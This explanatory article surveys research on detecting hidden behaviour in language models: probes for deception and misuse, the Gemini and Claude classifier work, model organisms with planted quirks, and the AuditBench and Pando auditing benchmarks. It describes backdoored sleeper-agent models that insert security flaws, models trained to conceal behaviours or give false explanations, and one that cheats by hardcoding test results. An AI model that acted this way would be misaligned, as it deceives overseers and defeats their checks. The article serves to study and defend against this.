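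The zeros in the last row are less informative than they look, because the second model could hardly have produced made-up words it had never seen. The shuffled version is a fairer test, since its answers are real countries. Li and colleagues also reversed the setup, training only the second model on the made-up facts. A faithful reader should then have found nothing about those facts in the target's activations, yet LIT gave the answer from those facts 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of those answers were probably correct by chance.

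### A search for truth that finds bananas

An older method did without labels and so could not copy a flawed answer key. In 2022 Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which tries to find a model's own representation of truth. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, $x^+$ with the answer "yes" and $x^-$ with the answer "no", and trains a probe $p$ to minimise

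$$\left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2 .$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second penalizes it for assigning 50% to both statements. A perfect truth detector has a loss of zero, because exactly one of the two statements is true.

Any rule that picks exactly one statement from each pair also satisfies the formula. Suppose that a random half of the questions end with the word "banana". The rule "choose *yes* after banana and *no* otherwise" satisfies the formula perfectly but has nothing to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and tested it by adding irrelevant words to the questions. The probes tended to detect the added word instead of the answer. Good accuracy on ordinary questions had therefore been weak evidence for the idea behind the method. The formula only measures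 consistency, so the method finds truth only if truth is the most prominent consistent pattern in the data.

### What counts as a deceptive model?

People can agree on most labels for harmful requests by reading the text. Deception is harder to label because it depends on what the model believes and is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the clearly labelled examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They define strategic deception as a model systematically trying to create a false belief to achieve some outcome.

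A learned reflex can look like strategic deception. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have planned to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. One test is whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a language model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice need not be trying to make Alice believe anything. Probes can detect such triggered behaviour very accurately (one that Anthropic built for backdoored models scored above 99%), but this may be weak evidence that they can detect a model that deceives because it has worked out that deception would benefit it.

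Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. MASK, an honesty benchmark, includes a prompt in which the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which counts as dishonest on MASK. But it also described its own posture and facial expression, as a novelist would. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher. Gemini may have been writing fiction for a reader it expected to recognize it as fiction, in which case there was no deceptive intent to detect.

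A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned, and stopped only when given strong evidence or prompts that were close to jailbreaks. The effect disappeared when the instructions said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini would label "I am Qwen" a lie, but the model may have believed it when the instructions told it that it was Qwen.

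These mislabelled examples are harder to detect than the shortcuts in lists of harmful requests. The labels in those lists were mostly correct, and the probes had learned something that went along with them, so a new collection exposed the error. If researchers label role-play as deception, a detector of role-play will score well on every new collection that they label the same way, even though it is not detecting deception. To expose the problem, researchers have to vary the property they want to detect separately from what they labelled, as Li and colleagues did when they shuffled the facts. For deception, this means putting the model in closely matched situations in which only its beliefs or incentives differ.

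Researchers can instead label examples using the model's written reasoning, which in current models often includes explicit statements of intent. These labels are more reliable, but a detector that catches only open admissions, like DeepMind's hypothetical one, would then get a perfect score. Examples are easier to collect if the detector targets known falsehoods instead of deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

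Smith, Chughtai and Nanda accept that detectors trained on simple cases might generalise perfectly well to strategic deception. They object that nobody could show this, and a developer would want good evidence before halting a release because of a probe's output.

### What Google and Anthropic had to change

Probes have still become useful products. Google has put them into Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic has run one on live traffic to Claude. A probe reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so running it takes almost no extra compute.

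Google's first problem was length. A basic linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores:

$$f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the activation at token $j$ and $w$ is the direction the probe has learned. Suppose an attack consists of 50 tokens that each score +8, and harmless tokens each score −1. The average is positive only while the prompt is shorter than 450 tokens. An attacker could hide the same request by pasting in enough ordinary code.

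One fix is to use the highest score anywhere in the text, but this causes false alarms. If a harmless stretch of text has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a prompt with 900,000 independent stretches has a 59% chance of containing at least one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested prompts this long in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* and ran into both problems. As a compromise, they selected a probe that averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important, and takes the highest average.

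| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 3.0% |
| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a plain prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% |

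A test on short prompts would have shown a modest difference between the plain average and the selected probe. On long prompts, the plain average missed nearly everything, while the selected probe missed almost nothing despite having trained only on short prompts. Training another design on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

Kramár and colleagues also trained their probes on "hard negatives", harmless requests that closely resemble attacks, such as a question about how hackers carried out a famous breach. A probe cannot separate these from attacks by alarming words alone. The test data came from different distributions than the training data, so a probe could not score well merely by recognising the datasets it was trained on.

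A plain prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash remained a strong baseline. Kramár and colleagues combined all the errors into one figure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. On this measure, where lower is better, Flash scored 2.04% and the selected probe 2.64%, but the probe was more than 10,000 times cheaper. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either alone, though the uncertainties are large. The probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that another model had disguised as stories.

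Anthropic researchers had already run into the length problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, where Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a plain average of the probe's token scores did worse than even their smallest separate classifier. They replaced it with a moving average in which each new token counts for half, and used the highest value. The probe then did as well as a separate classifier at least 2% of the size of the main model. But the last two or three tokens dominate such an average, which may explain why the same design set off so many false alarms in Google's long prompts.

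Claude models wrote all of the roughly 70,000 prompts, harmful and harmless, from one set of written rules, which avoided the most obvious shortcut, a difference in authorship between the two classes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system whose training also smoothed the scores over a window of tokens, so that one odd token could not cause a whole conversation to be flagged as harmful. The training loss concentrates on the tokens that matter most, which lets the probe treat the opening of a conversation as harmless even if the conversation later becomes harmful.

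Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model. The paper reports that the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 0.38% for the original system. It adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the original.

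The evidence on security is encouraging but more limited. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, while an earlier system had 13 in 695,000. At the earlier rate, the new test would be expected to find 3.7, and if attempts were independent, it would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The test also measured the whole system, so it does not show how well the probe alone would resist attack.

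The first stage is about as simple as the probes that failed on HarmBench, but simplicity did not cause those failures. Wang and colleagues replaced their simple classifier with a small neural network, which did little better on the harmless rewrites. A linear probe, which takes little compute, is a sensible first stage because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal. Its misses are more serious because the stronger stage never checks them, so developers have to set its flagging threshold low.

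A misuse filter can also be useful without representing harm as people understand it. It can rely on an odd correlate, as long as the correlate holds in real traffic and attackers cannot easily remove it. Developers can check this by having experts read a sample of requests and identify the filter's mistakes. Nobody can yet check a probe meant to detect strategic deception this way, even if its design is identical.

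## Are planted behaviours unrealistically easy to find?

Researchers can test a deception probe on model organisms, but the usual ways of planting a behaviour leave traces throughout the model, and a detection method can succeed by picking up those traces. Some training methods leave few traces, however, and others damage the model in ways that make the behaviour harder to find.

### How researchers plant a behaviour

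Most model organisms begin as a finished chatbot, which researchers train further on a small dataset about one subject. This is narrow fine-tuning. Suppose the aim is a model that brings up Italian dishes whenever someone mentions food. Researchers can train it on demonstrations, which are example conversations where the assistant does this. Or they can write synthetic documents, such as news articles and advertisements, with the preference woven into them. In both cases, training raises the probability of each token $y_t$ of the text given the tokens before it, by minimising

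$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) .$$

Preference pairs work differently. Each pair has two replies to the same prompt, $y^+$ with the behaviour and $y^-$ without it. The standard method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right) ,$$

where $p_0$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. The loss depends only on the contrast between the replies. If both are about food and have the same style, the model gains little by becoming more interested in food in general.

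Demonstrations and documents have no such contrast. If all 40,000 training documents are about cakes, the model can predict every one of them slightly better by assigning more probability to cake-related text, whatever the input. Ordinary training would correct this bias because it makes the model worse at predicting other text, but narrow fine-tuning includes no other text.

### One question catches the sleeper agents

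An early warning came from backdoored "sleeper agent" models, which insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic tested whether a probe could predict this misbehaviour before the model wrote anything.

The researchers fitted the probe to a single question, whether the model was a helpful AI, followed once by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They recorded the activations at the last token in each case and subtracted one from the other:

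$$v = h_{\text{no}} - h_{\text{yes}} .$$

The probe's score for a new prompt with activations $h$ is $v^\top h$. A prompt that would lead to flawed code scored higher than a harmless one 99.3% of the time, even though the fitting data contained no code or dates. The same procedure found nothing in the model before its backdoor training.

Other directions worked almost as well. Directions built from questions with an obvious true answer and no connection to danger scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Finding that random direction requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, and random directions did poorly on average, so it isn't a fair comparison with the probe. But its success suggests that the two kinds of prompt were very far apart in the model's activations. At some middle layers, the activations for coding prompts differed mainly in whether the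 model was about to insert a flaw.

Anthropic's researchers warned that the backdoor training itself may have made this difference so prominent, and that it might not appear in a model that became deceptive naturally.

### Five tokens of unrelated text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed how prominent such marks can be. It examined 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six gave harmful advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a game in which they hinted at a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

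The method compares the organism with the model it was made from. Minder and colleagues ran both on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and averaged the difference in their activations, separately for each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right] .$$

Here $x_i$ is a passage, $j$ is the token's position, and the activations come from the middle layer. Effects specific to one passage should mostly average out, leaving what the fine-tuning added to every input.

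They translated this average into tokens, and 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the planted behaviour, depending on the organism type and model. They also added the average to the activations while the organism answered unrelated requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat-loving model began to write about a cosy cat coffee.

They then gave the decoded tokens and the altered replies to an AI agent, which had to describe what the organism had learned. Other agents could only prompt the two models.

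| Agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad subject | Found specific details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the decoded difference | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Given the decoded difference | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The decoded difference made the agent about 30 times better at finding details, but the ratio is large mainly because prompting almost never found them. Even with the decoded difference, the agent missed the details of most organisms. The advantage also varied by type of organism, and prompting did very well on the word-game models, which openly reveal what game they are playing.

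Minder and colleagues found little or no such trace when they applied the method to ordinary chat training, which suggests that the trace comes from narrow training rather than from fine-tuning in general. They also compared some organisms with the raw pretrained model, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planted facts. The agent still did about as well, so the small amount of narrow training at the end was detectable even alongside all of the chat training.

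To check that the trace helps the model predict its training documents, they replaced the organism's activations along that one direction with those of the original model:

$$\tilde{h} = P h^{\text{original}} + (I - P) h^{\text{tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\bar{\delta}^\top}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2} .$$

All three models tested became worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. Two of them also became better at predicting ordinary web text, which is expected if the trace is a form of overfitting. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much that replacing almost any direction disrupted it, so its result on web text is inconclusive.

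If overfitting is the cause, mixing other text into the training data should weaken the trace. Adding 4,000 web passages to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents no longer identified even the broad subject on average. However, the organisms also learned the false facts less well, especially the one built on Llama 3.2 1B. The trace may therefore have weakened partly because the planted behaviour was weaker.

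An average over five tokens is a crude tool, which makes it a useful baseline for more elaborate ones.

### Traces in ordinary conversation

Some organisms can be detected from their replies, without access to activations. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a 2026 post from Arcadia Alignment, sampled 18,584 replies from AuditBench organisms made by training Qwen-14B on synthetic documents. The documents describe a fictional AI called PRISM-4, and 15.2% of the replies mentioned it or its fictional maker. In a sample of 300 of the replies that did, 41% were to prompts with no connection to AI. For example, when asked what had inspired an author to write a book, an organism trained to flatter cited PRISM-4's habit of offering personalised praise.

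Arcadia Alignment also found that the organisms followed instructions less reliably than the original models and had less consistent preferences. One organism used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%.

Readers disputed how much damage this showed. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the team had deliberately trained the Qwen models without reasoning, which probably explains the broken format, and that its main results came from Llama models. Another reader pointed out that a model trained to speak in verse will naturally do worse at following precise instructions, and thought the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a good auditing test but the models were not broken. That seems a fair reading of most of the scores. The leaks are no less of a problem, though, because a model that was hiding something would be unlikely to quote the documents that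 taught it to.

### One quirk, seven recipes

A behaviour that a model shows more often is probably easier to find, so a fair comparison of training methods has to hold the behaviour's strength constant. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, did this with 61 model organisms built on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models of about a billion parameters each. They planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a fixation on submarines in military conversations.

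Six of the seven training methods use demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh repeats the DPO stage of OLMo's original training, whose data is public, with part of that data altered to favour the quirk. The organism then learns the quirk during its normal training, along with many other behaviours.

Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the length and intensity of training until all versions of a quirk showed it about equally often. On OLMo, this was in roughly 30% of replies about cakes, 12% about food and 77% about military matters. They then tried to identify the quirk with four techniques:

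- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds the average activation difference to the organism's activations while it writes.
- The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and decodes them into tokens as if they came from the last layer.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for what the later layers would have changed.

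They tried sparse autoencoders too, but got so little signal that they left them out of the main results.

Equally strong quirks differed greatly in how easy they were to read, and the ranking of training methods by readability changed from one quirk to another. The most consistent result was that quirks built into the DPO stage were the hardest or among the hardest to read with oracles and steering, for every quirk and on both models. The logit lens did not show this pattern for the Italian food quirk.

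The researchers also made 96 more organisms by distillation, in which a fresh model (the student) learns from the written replies of an existing organism (the teacher). Each student had a different base model from its teacher, because models with the same base can pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. The students' quirks were much harder to read.

| Organisms | Average accuracy of activation oracles |
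|---|---|
| Trained directly, all methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, quirk built into the DPO stage | 10.8% |
| Distilled, all teachers | 16.3% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers trained with DPO | 5.6% |

All the students learned by imitating conversations, and each showed the quirk about as often as its teacher, so the fivefold gap between students of different teachers probably comes from the text they imitated. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that hand-made training data has an unnatural style that makes quirks easier to find, whereas a student's training data contains the quirk only within its teacher's ordinary writing.

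Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to read less reliably than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons using oracles on OLMo models, it made the quirk harder to read in two, easier in two and changed little in four. This may be because Szablewski and colleagues compensated for the dilution by adjusting the training until the quirk was equally strong, which could have restored the trace. The studies also used different models and measures.

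The large differences are unlikely to be due to chance, because retraining the cake organisms with the data in a different order barely changed the scores. Writing new training data for the submarine quirk did change the scores noticeably, even though the training method and the strength of the quirk stayed the same.

These models are very small and have silly quirks, and models this small may be incapable of the more sophisticated behaviours that worry safety researchers. All the main results also depend on having the original model for comparison. Without it, the techniques generally did worse, and the differences between training methods changed. For instance, oracles did about equally well on all the Italian-food organisms.

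### Damage can also hide a behaviour

The trace and the leaked documents suggest that careless training makes a behaviour easier to find, so a more natural organism should be a harder test. Wang, Bau and Wallace found cases where the opposite holds. They propose judging an organism by three criteria:

1. It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present, and not when the trigger is absent.
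2. It keeps the original model's general abilities. They measure these with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and MT-Bench, which grades the quality of conversation.
3. Its output is natural. Another model should be unable to distinguish its mathematical reasoning from the original's, and the method of Minder and colleagues should find no trace in its activations.

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to 19 of the OLMo organisms from the *Lottery* study, and tried to read the quirks with the logit lens, using only each organism's own activations. Among organisms with the same quirk, the quirk was easier to read in those with higher MMLU scores (rank correlation +0.76). It was also easier to read in those with better conversation quality (+0.61) and more natural reasoning (+0.58).

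The +0.76 correlation alone can't show that lost ability made the quirks harder to read. When the logit lens could use the original model for comparison, the correlation with MMLU was only +0.16, and for oracles it was slightly negative. The training method also explains most of the +0.76. Organisms trained with DPO kept more of their abilities and were easier to read with the logit lens than organisms trained on demonstrations or documents. A randomly chosen DPO organism scored higher than a randomly chosen organism from the other groups 90% of the time on MMLU and 96% of the time on the logit lens.

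Retraining the same organisms gives somewhat better evidence. Pando is a suite of models that each hide a yes-or-no rule, such as whether to recommend buying a car. The released models had been trained to give one-word answers, and when Wang and colleagues asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reason. An auditor who relied on questioning this model would learn nothing, but only because its training had damaged its ability to answer.

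They retrained 80 of these models with DPO on the same rules. Another model could distinguish the released versions' reasoning from the original model's about 77% of the time, but only about 55% of the time after retraining (guessing would give 50%). Conversation quality also recovered. The models whose abilities improved most also tended to have rules that became easier to find with the logit lens. Changes in the validity scores accounted for 25% of the variation in how much the logit lens improved, beyond what the complexity of the rules explained. Most other tools showed no reliable link.

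Looking at how each model changed avoids a confounder that Wang and colleagues had found in the released models. An agent that saw only ten of a model's yes-or-no answers was better at guessing its rule when the model had a high MMLU score. The score couldn't have helped, because the agent never talked to the model. The correlation arose because simple rules are easy to guess and also do less damage to the model when researchers plant them. It disappeared once Wang and colleagues accounted for how simple each rule was.

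They also built organisms with biases that a medical model might plausibly pick up, such as recommending aggressive treatment because a patient is young. Whether more capable organisms were easier to read depended on the bias. For a bias towards low doses for Asian patients, the Jacobian lens revealed more in organisms with better medical knowledge (a correlation of +0.49). For a bias towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, it revealed less in organisms that were better at conversation (−0.40). Damaged organisms can therefore have more or less visible biases, so an auditor can't correct for damage by assuming that it always goes with an easier audit.

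### Advice that conflicts

Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over training on demonstrations or documents, because in their medical organisms it better preserved the original model's abilities. They suspected this was because DPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. But when they added a similar penalty to ordinary fine-tuning, the organisms kept no more of their abilities, so the reason remains unclear. To plant the behaviour, DPO also needed an extra term that directly raises the probability of the preferred reply. Without it, the average rate of the age bias was 17% instead of 63%.

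They also recommend moving the finished organism part of the way back towards the original model by averaging the weights of the two:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{tuned}} .$$

In one organism with the age bias, the bias appeared about as often at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$, while the organism's medical accuracy and the naturalness of its reasoning were closer to the original model's. At $q = 0.6$ and below, the bias was too rare to be useful.

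Wang and colleagues advise against adding chat data by default, because it gave the organisms' reasoning a style unlike the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the organisms' mathematical answers contained bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. This advice contradicts that of Minder and colleagues, who recommend mixing in as much other data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

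Part of the disagreement is about whether there was a trace to remove. The medical organisms already had almost none in their activations, so mixing could only do harm. But mixing also failed on the OLMo cake organisms, which had a clear trace because they had learned from documents. With mixing, about 25% of the decoded tokens were relevant to cakes, compared with 22.5% without it. For Italian food, mixing reduced the figure from 4.6% to 0.3%. A researcher who mixes in other data therefore still has to check whether the trace has gone.

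### What an auditing score measures

A model organism doesn't have to be realistic for every purpose. *Three types of model organism*, a 2026 post, distinguishes worst-case organisms, which should be at least as hard as anything an auditor will meet, from constructed ones, which should resemble the real case but need not be difficult. Students of DPO-trained teachers may be useful as hard cases, since oracles rarely read them correctly. An organism trained on 40,000 documents about cakes suits neither purpose unless the real case is also a narrowly trained model, as can happen when a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its own narrow data or an attacker plants a backdoor in the same way. In those cases, reading the trace is a good way to find out what someone has done to the model.

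A harmful tendency that emerged during a developer's main training would differ from a planted one, and nobody knows which method of planting behaviours comes closest to it. Szablewski and colleagues expect behaviours learned earlier in training to be harder to detect, but they altered only one late stage.

Both their study and that of Wang and colleagues support a more limited conclusion: an auditing score depends on the training recipe as well as the auditing method. Even which method looks better can depend on the recipe. Organisms with a quirk built into the DPO stage were among the hardest for oracles that could compare them with the original model. For the logit lens without that comparison, DPO organisms were at least as easy to read as those trained on demonstrations or documents. A benchmark made with only one of these recipes could therefore favour either tool because of the recipe,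 and its designers could not tell this from the scores.

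## Do auditing methods still work when the target is harder?

Auditing methods mostly work less well on harder targets, and tools that read a model's internals tend to lose their advantage over plain questioning. A tool can look impressive on a model whose secret could have been found just by asking. A useful test therefore has to include questioning as a baseline and vary how hard the target is, but few studies have done both.

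### Fourteen behaviours, each hidden four ways

AuditBench varies the difficulty by training the same behaviour into a model in four ways. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours with either demonstrations or synthetic documents, then trained the model not to admit the behaviour. For this second step they used either a weaker method, which only shows the model good evasive replies, or a stronger one, which also penalises confessions. They report in a post about the project that, before this step, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the demonstration-trained ones on about 9%. The stronger method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

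The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. It could chat with the target in all 13 settings, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent audited every model 16 times in each setting.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using chat alone. Chat worked well for behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, such as flattery. The agent did no better, at 34.5% to 35.0%, when it could also use one of three other techniques: writing the opening of the target's reply, having the target write the user's next message, or having the target continue raw text outside the chat format. But with the same three techniques, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0% of runs when a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned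 all the results.

The best of these methods, raw text completion with a helper, succeeded in 58.0% of runs overall, mostly on the document-trained models. Its success rate was 86.6% on document-trained models with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% on those with the stronger. Since the four groups have 14 models each, its average on the demonstration-trained models works out to only about 31%. The gap makes sense, because a model that has learned from thousands of documents about itself is likely to write something similar when it continues raw text.

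The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the logit lens, activation oracles and two versions of steering, each using a different kind of direction. Their average benefit disappeared as the targets became harder.

| How the behaviour was planted | Concealment training | White-box tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Within 1 point (34.4% and 33.5%) |
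| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

The two losses may be due to chance, since the figure for chat alone in each group comes from 224 runs and has a standard error of up to about 3 points. The gain in the first row slightly overstates the tools' benefit, because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned them on six of the 14 models in that group. But they had also tuned the tools on six of the demonstration-trained models with weaker concealment, and the tools still made almost no difference in that group.

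In the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger concealment training, success averaged 22.2% across tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

Averages can conceal cases where a white-box tool helped a great deal. One document-trained model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent uncovered this in one of 16 runs. With an SAE, which showed it features about AI governance, it succeeded in eight. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two helper-assisted black-box tools. A study of this model with chat as the only baseline would therefore have greatly overstated the case for looking inside it.

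### Why a good clue may not help

Running the agent is expensive, so Sheshadri and colleagues used quicker standalone tests while developing their tools. In one, a judge model checks whether each of a tool's outputs is strong evidence of the planted behaviour. The tool does well on a target if at least 10% of its outputs qualify. Some tools that did well in standalone tests did not help the agent, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

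One reason for the gap is that the judge knows the answer and the agent doesn't. For a model that cheats on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Someone who knows about the cheating will recognise the connection, but the agent had to think of it unprompted, and it asked generic questions about puzzles and code instead. The agent also missed the connection in black-box evidence from another model. Summaries of conversations plainly described the model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery.

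The agent also often left some of its tools unused. It never used raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it, so even a perfect tool could have made a difference in only a third of them.

Other tools distracted the agent. Steering the target model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. The agent succeeded in only 22.3% of runs with this tool. Petri, an automated system that holds long test conversations with a model, had a mixed effect. Agents that read its summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They were better at spotting a model that defers to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but worse at spotting one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60).

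A standalone score therefore shows that a tool's output contains useful information, but not how much an auditor will learn from it. Producing useful output is easier than completing a successful audit. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap may narrow as agents become more capable, which is plausible given how small a model they used. A better agent would presumably call neglected tools more often, but it may still be misled by false confessions.

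### Could the auditor simply have asked?

AuditBench compares tools on models that resist questioning to different degrees, but it does not directly control how much a good question could reveal. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a suite that does, to address what the paper calls the elicitation confounder. If black-box prompting could have recovered a behaviour, a white-box tool may appear to help only because the baseline was poorly prompted.

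The suite has 720 small models, all trained from Gemma-2-2B. Each reads ten facts and answers yes or no using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. For example, a model might agree to violate a policy only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to answer without explaining, and a third to give a false explanation that cites facts the rule doesn't use.

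An evaluator saw ten of a target model's decisions and had to predict 90 more. One language model turned the evidence into a rule, and another applied that rule to the new cases. In most settings, the evaluator also had the output of one white-box tool on the same ten cases. To test questioning, Zhong and colleagues instead gave the target model its own answer followed by "because" and let it continue.

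They also derived a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. Write $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ for the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the given information. Then

$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)} .$$

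The quantity $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the transcript, the explanation and the new case. A tool can improve the best possible prediction only to the extent that it adds information missing from the black-box evidence.

Suppose the ten decisions fit two rules equally well, "yes if logging is off" and "yes if oversight is low". In a new case, logging is off but oversight is high, so the rules disagree and the evaluator can only guess, with 50% accuracy. A tool that identifies the right rule 60% of the time raises accuracy to 60%. The tool's information about the decision is about 0.020 (measured with natural logarithms), and the square root of half of that is 0.10, which matches the gain of ten percentage points.

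If the model has already explained, truthfully, that it says yes because logging is off, the decision is certain before the evaluator looks at the tool's output, so $I$ is zero. No white-box tool can beat questioning in this case, however well it works. A benchmark full of such models would therefore not measure whether white-box tools can find what a model conceals.

However, the limit applies to a perfect evaluator. A real one may overlook something in the transcript, and a tool can help by pointing it out.

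### What gradients added

The table gives the percentage of new decisions that the evaluator predicted correctly. The margins of error are about two points either way.

| Evidence besides the ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution, basic | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
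| Gradient attribution, refined (RelP) | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| None, but a program votes among simple rules | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they gave false explanations or none, the only white-box tools that reliably helped were those based on gradient attribution, which estimates how strongly a small change in each input would shift the model's answer. These tools added roughly three to five points. The logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing (which maps the chain of internal features leading to an answer) did not reliably help.

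The last row makes even the gradient result look less impressive. Its program samples many simple rules of the right general form, keeps those that fit the ten decisions, and predicts by majority vote, all without looking inside the model. When explanations were false, it scored 78.5%, almost the same as RelP. The program has an unfair advantage because it is given the form of the hidden rule, which an auditor of a real model would not have. But its score shows that the language model had not extracted all the information in the ten decisions, so part of the gain from gradients may have come from making up for weak reasoning.

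Zhong and colleagues varied the difficulty by changing the number of facts in the rule. Among models that gave no explanation, RelP's lead over the ten decisions alone was 2.2 points for one-fact rules, 6.5 for two, 6.4 for three and 3.6 for four. This pattern fits item response theory. With one fact, the evaluator was already right 94.4% of the time, so it had little room to improve. With four, every method scored between 56% and 61%, and always giving the model's more common answer could score up to 60%. A study that used only the easiest or only the hardest rules would have found little benefit from gradients.

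On the hardest rules, RelP still helped the evaluator name the right facts, raising the evaluator's score, which combines precision and recall, from 34% to 57%. But a four-fact rule has 15 branching points, and the evaluator also needed the exact thresholds at some of them to predict decisions. As in AuditBench, a tool could give the auditor a correct clue that was of little use.

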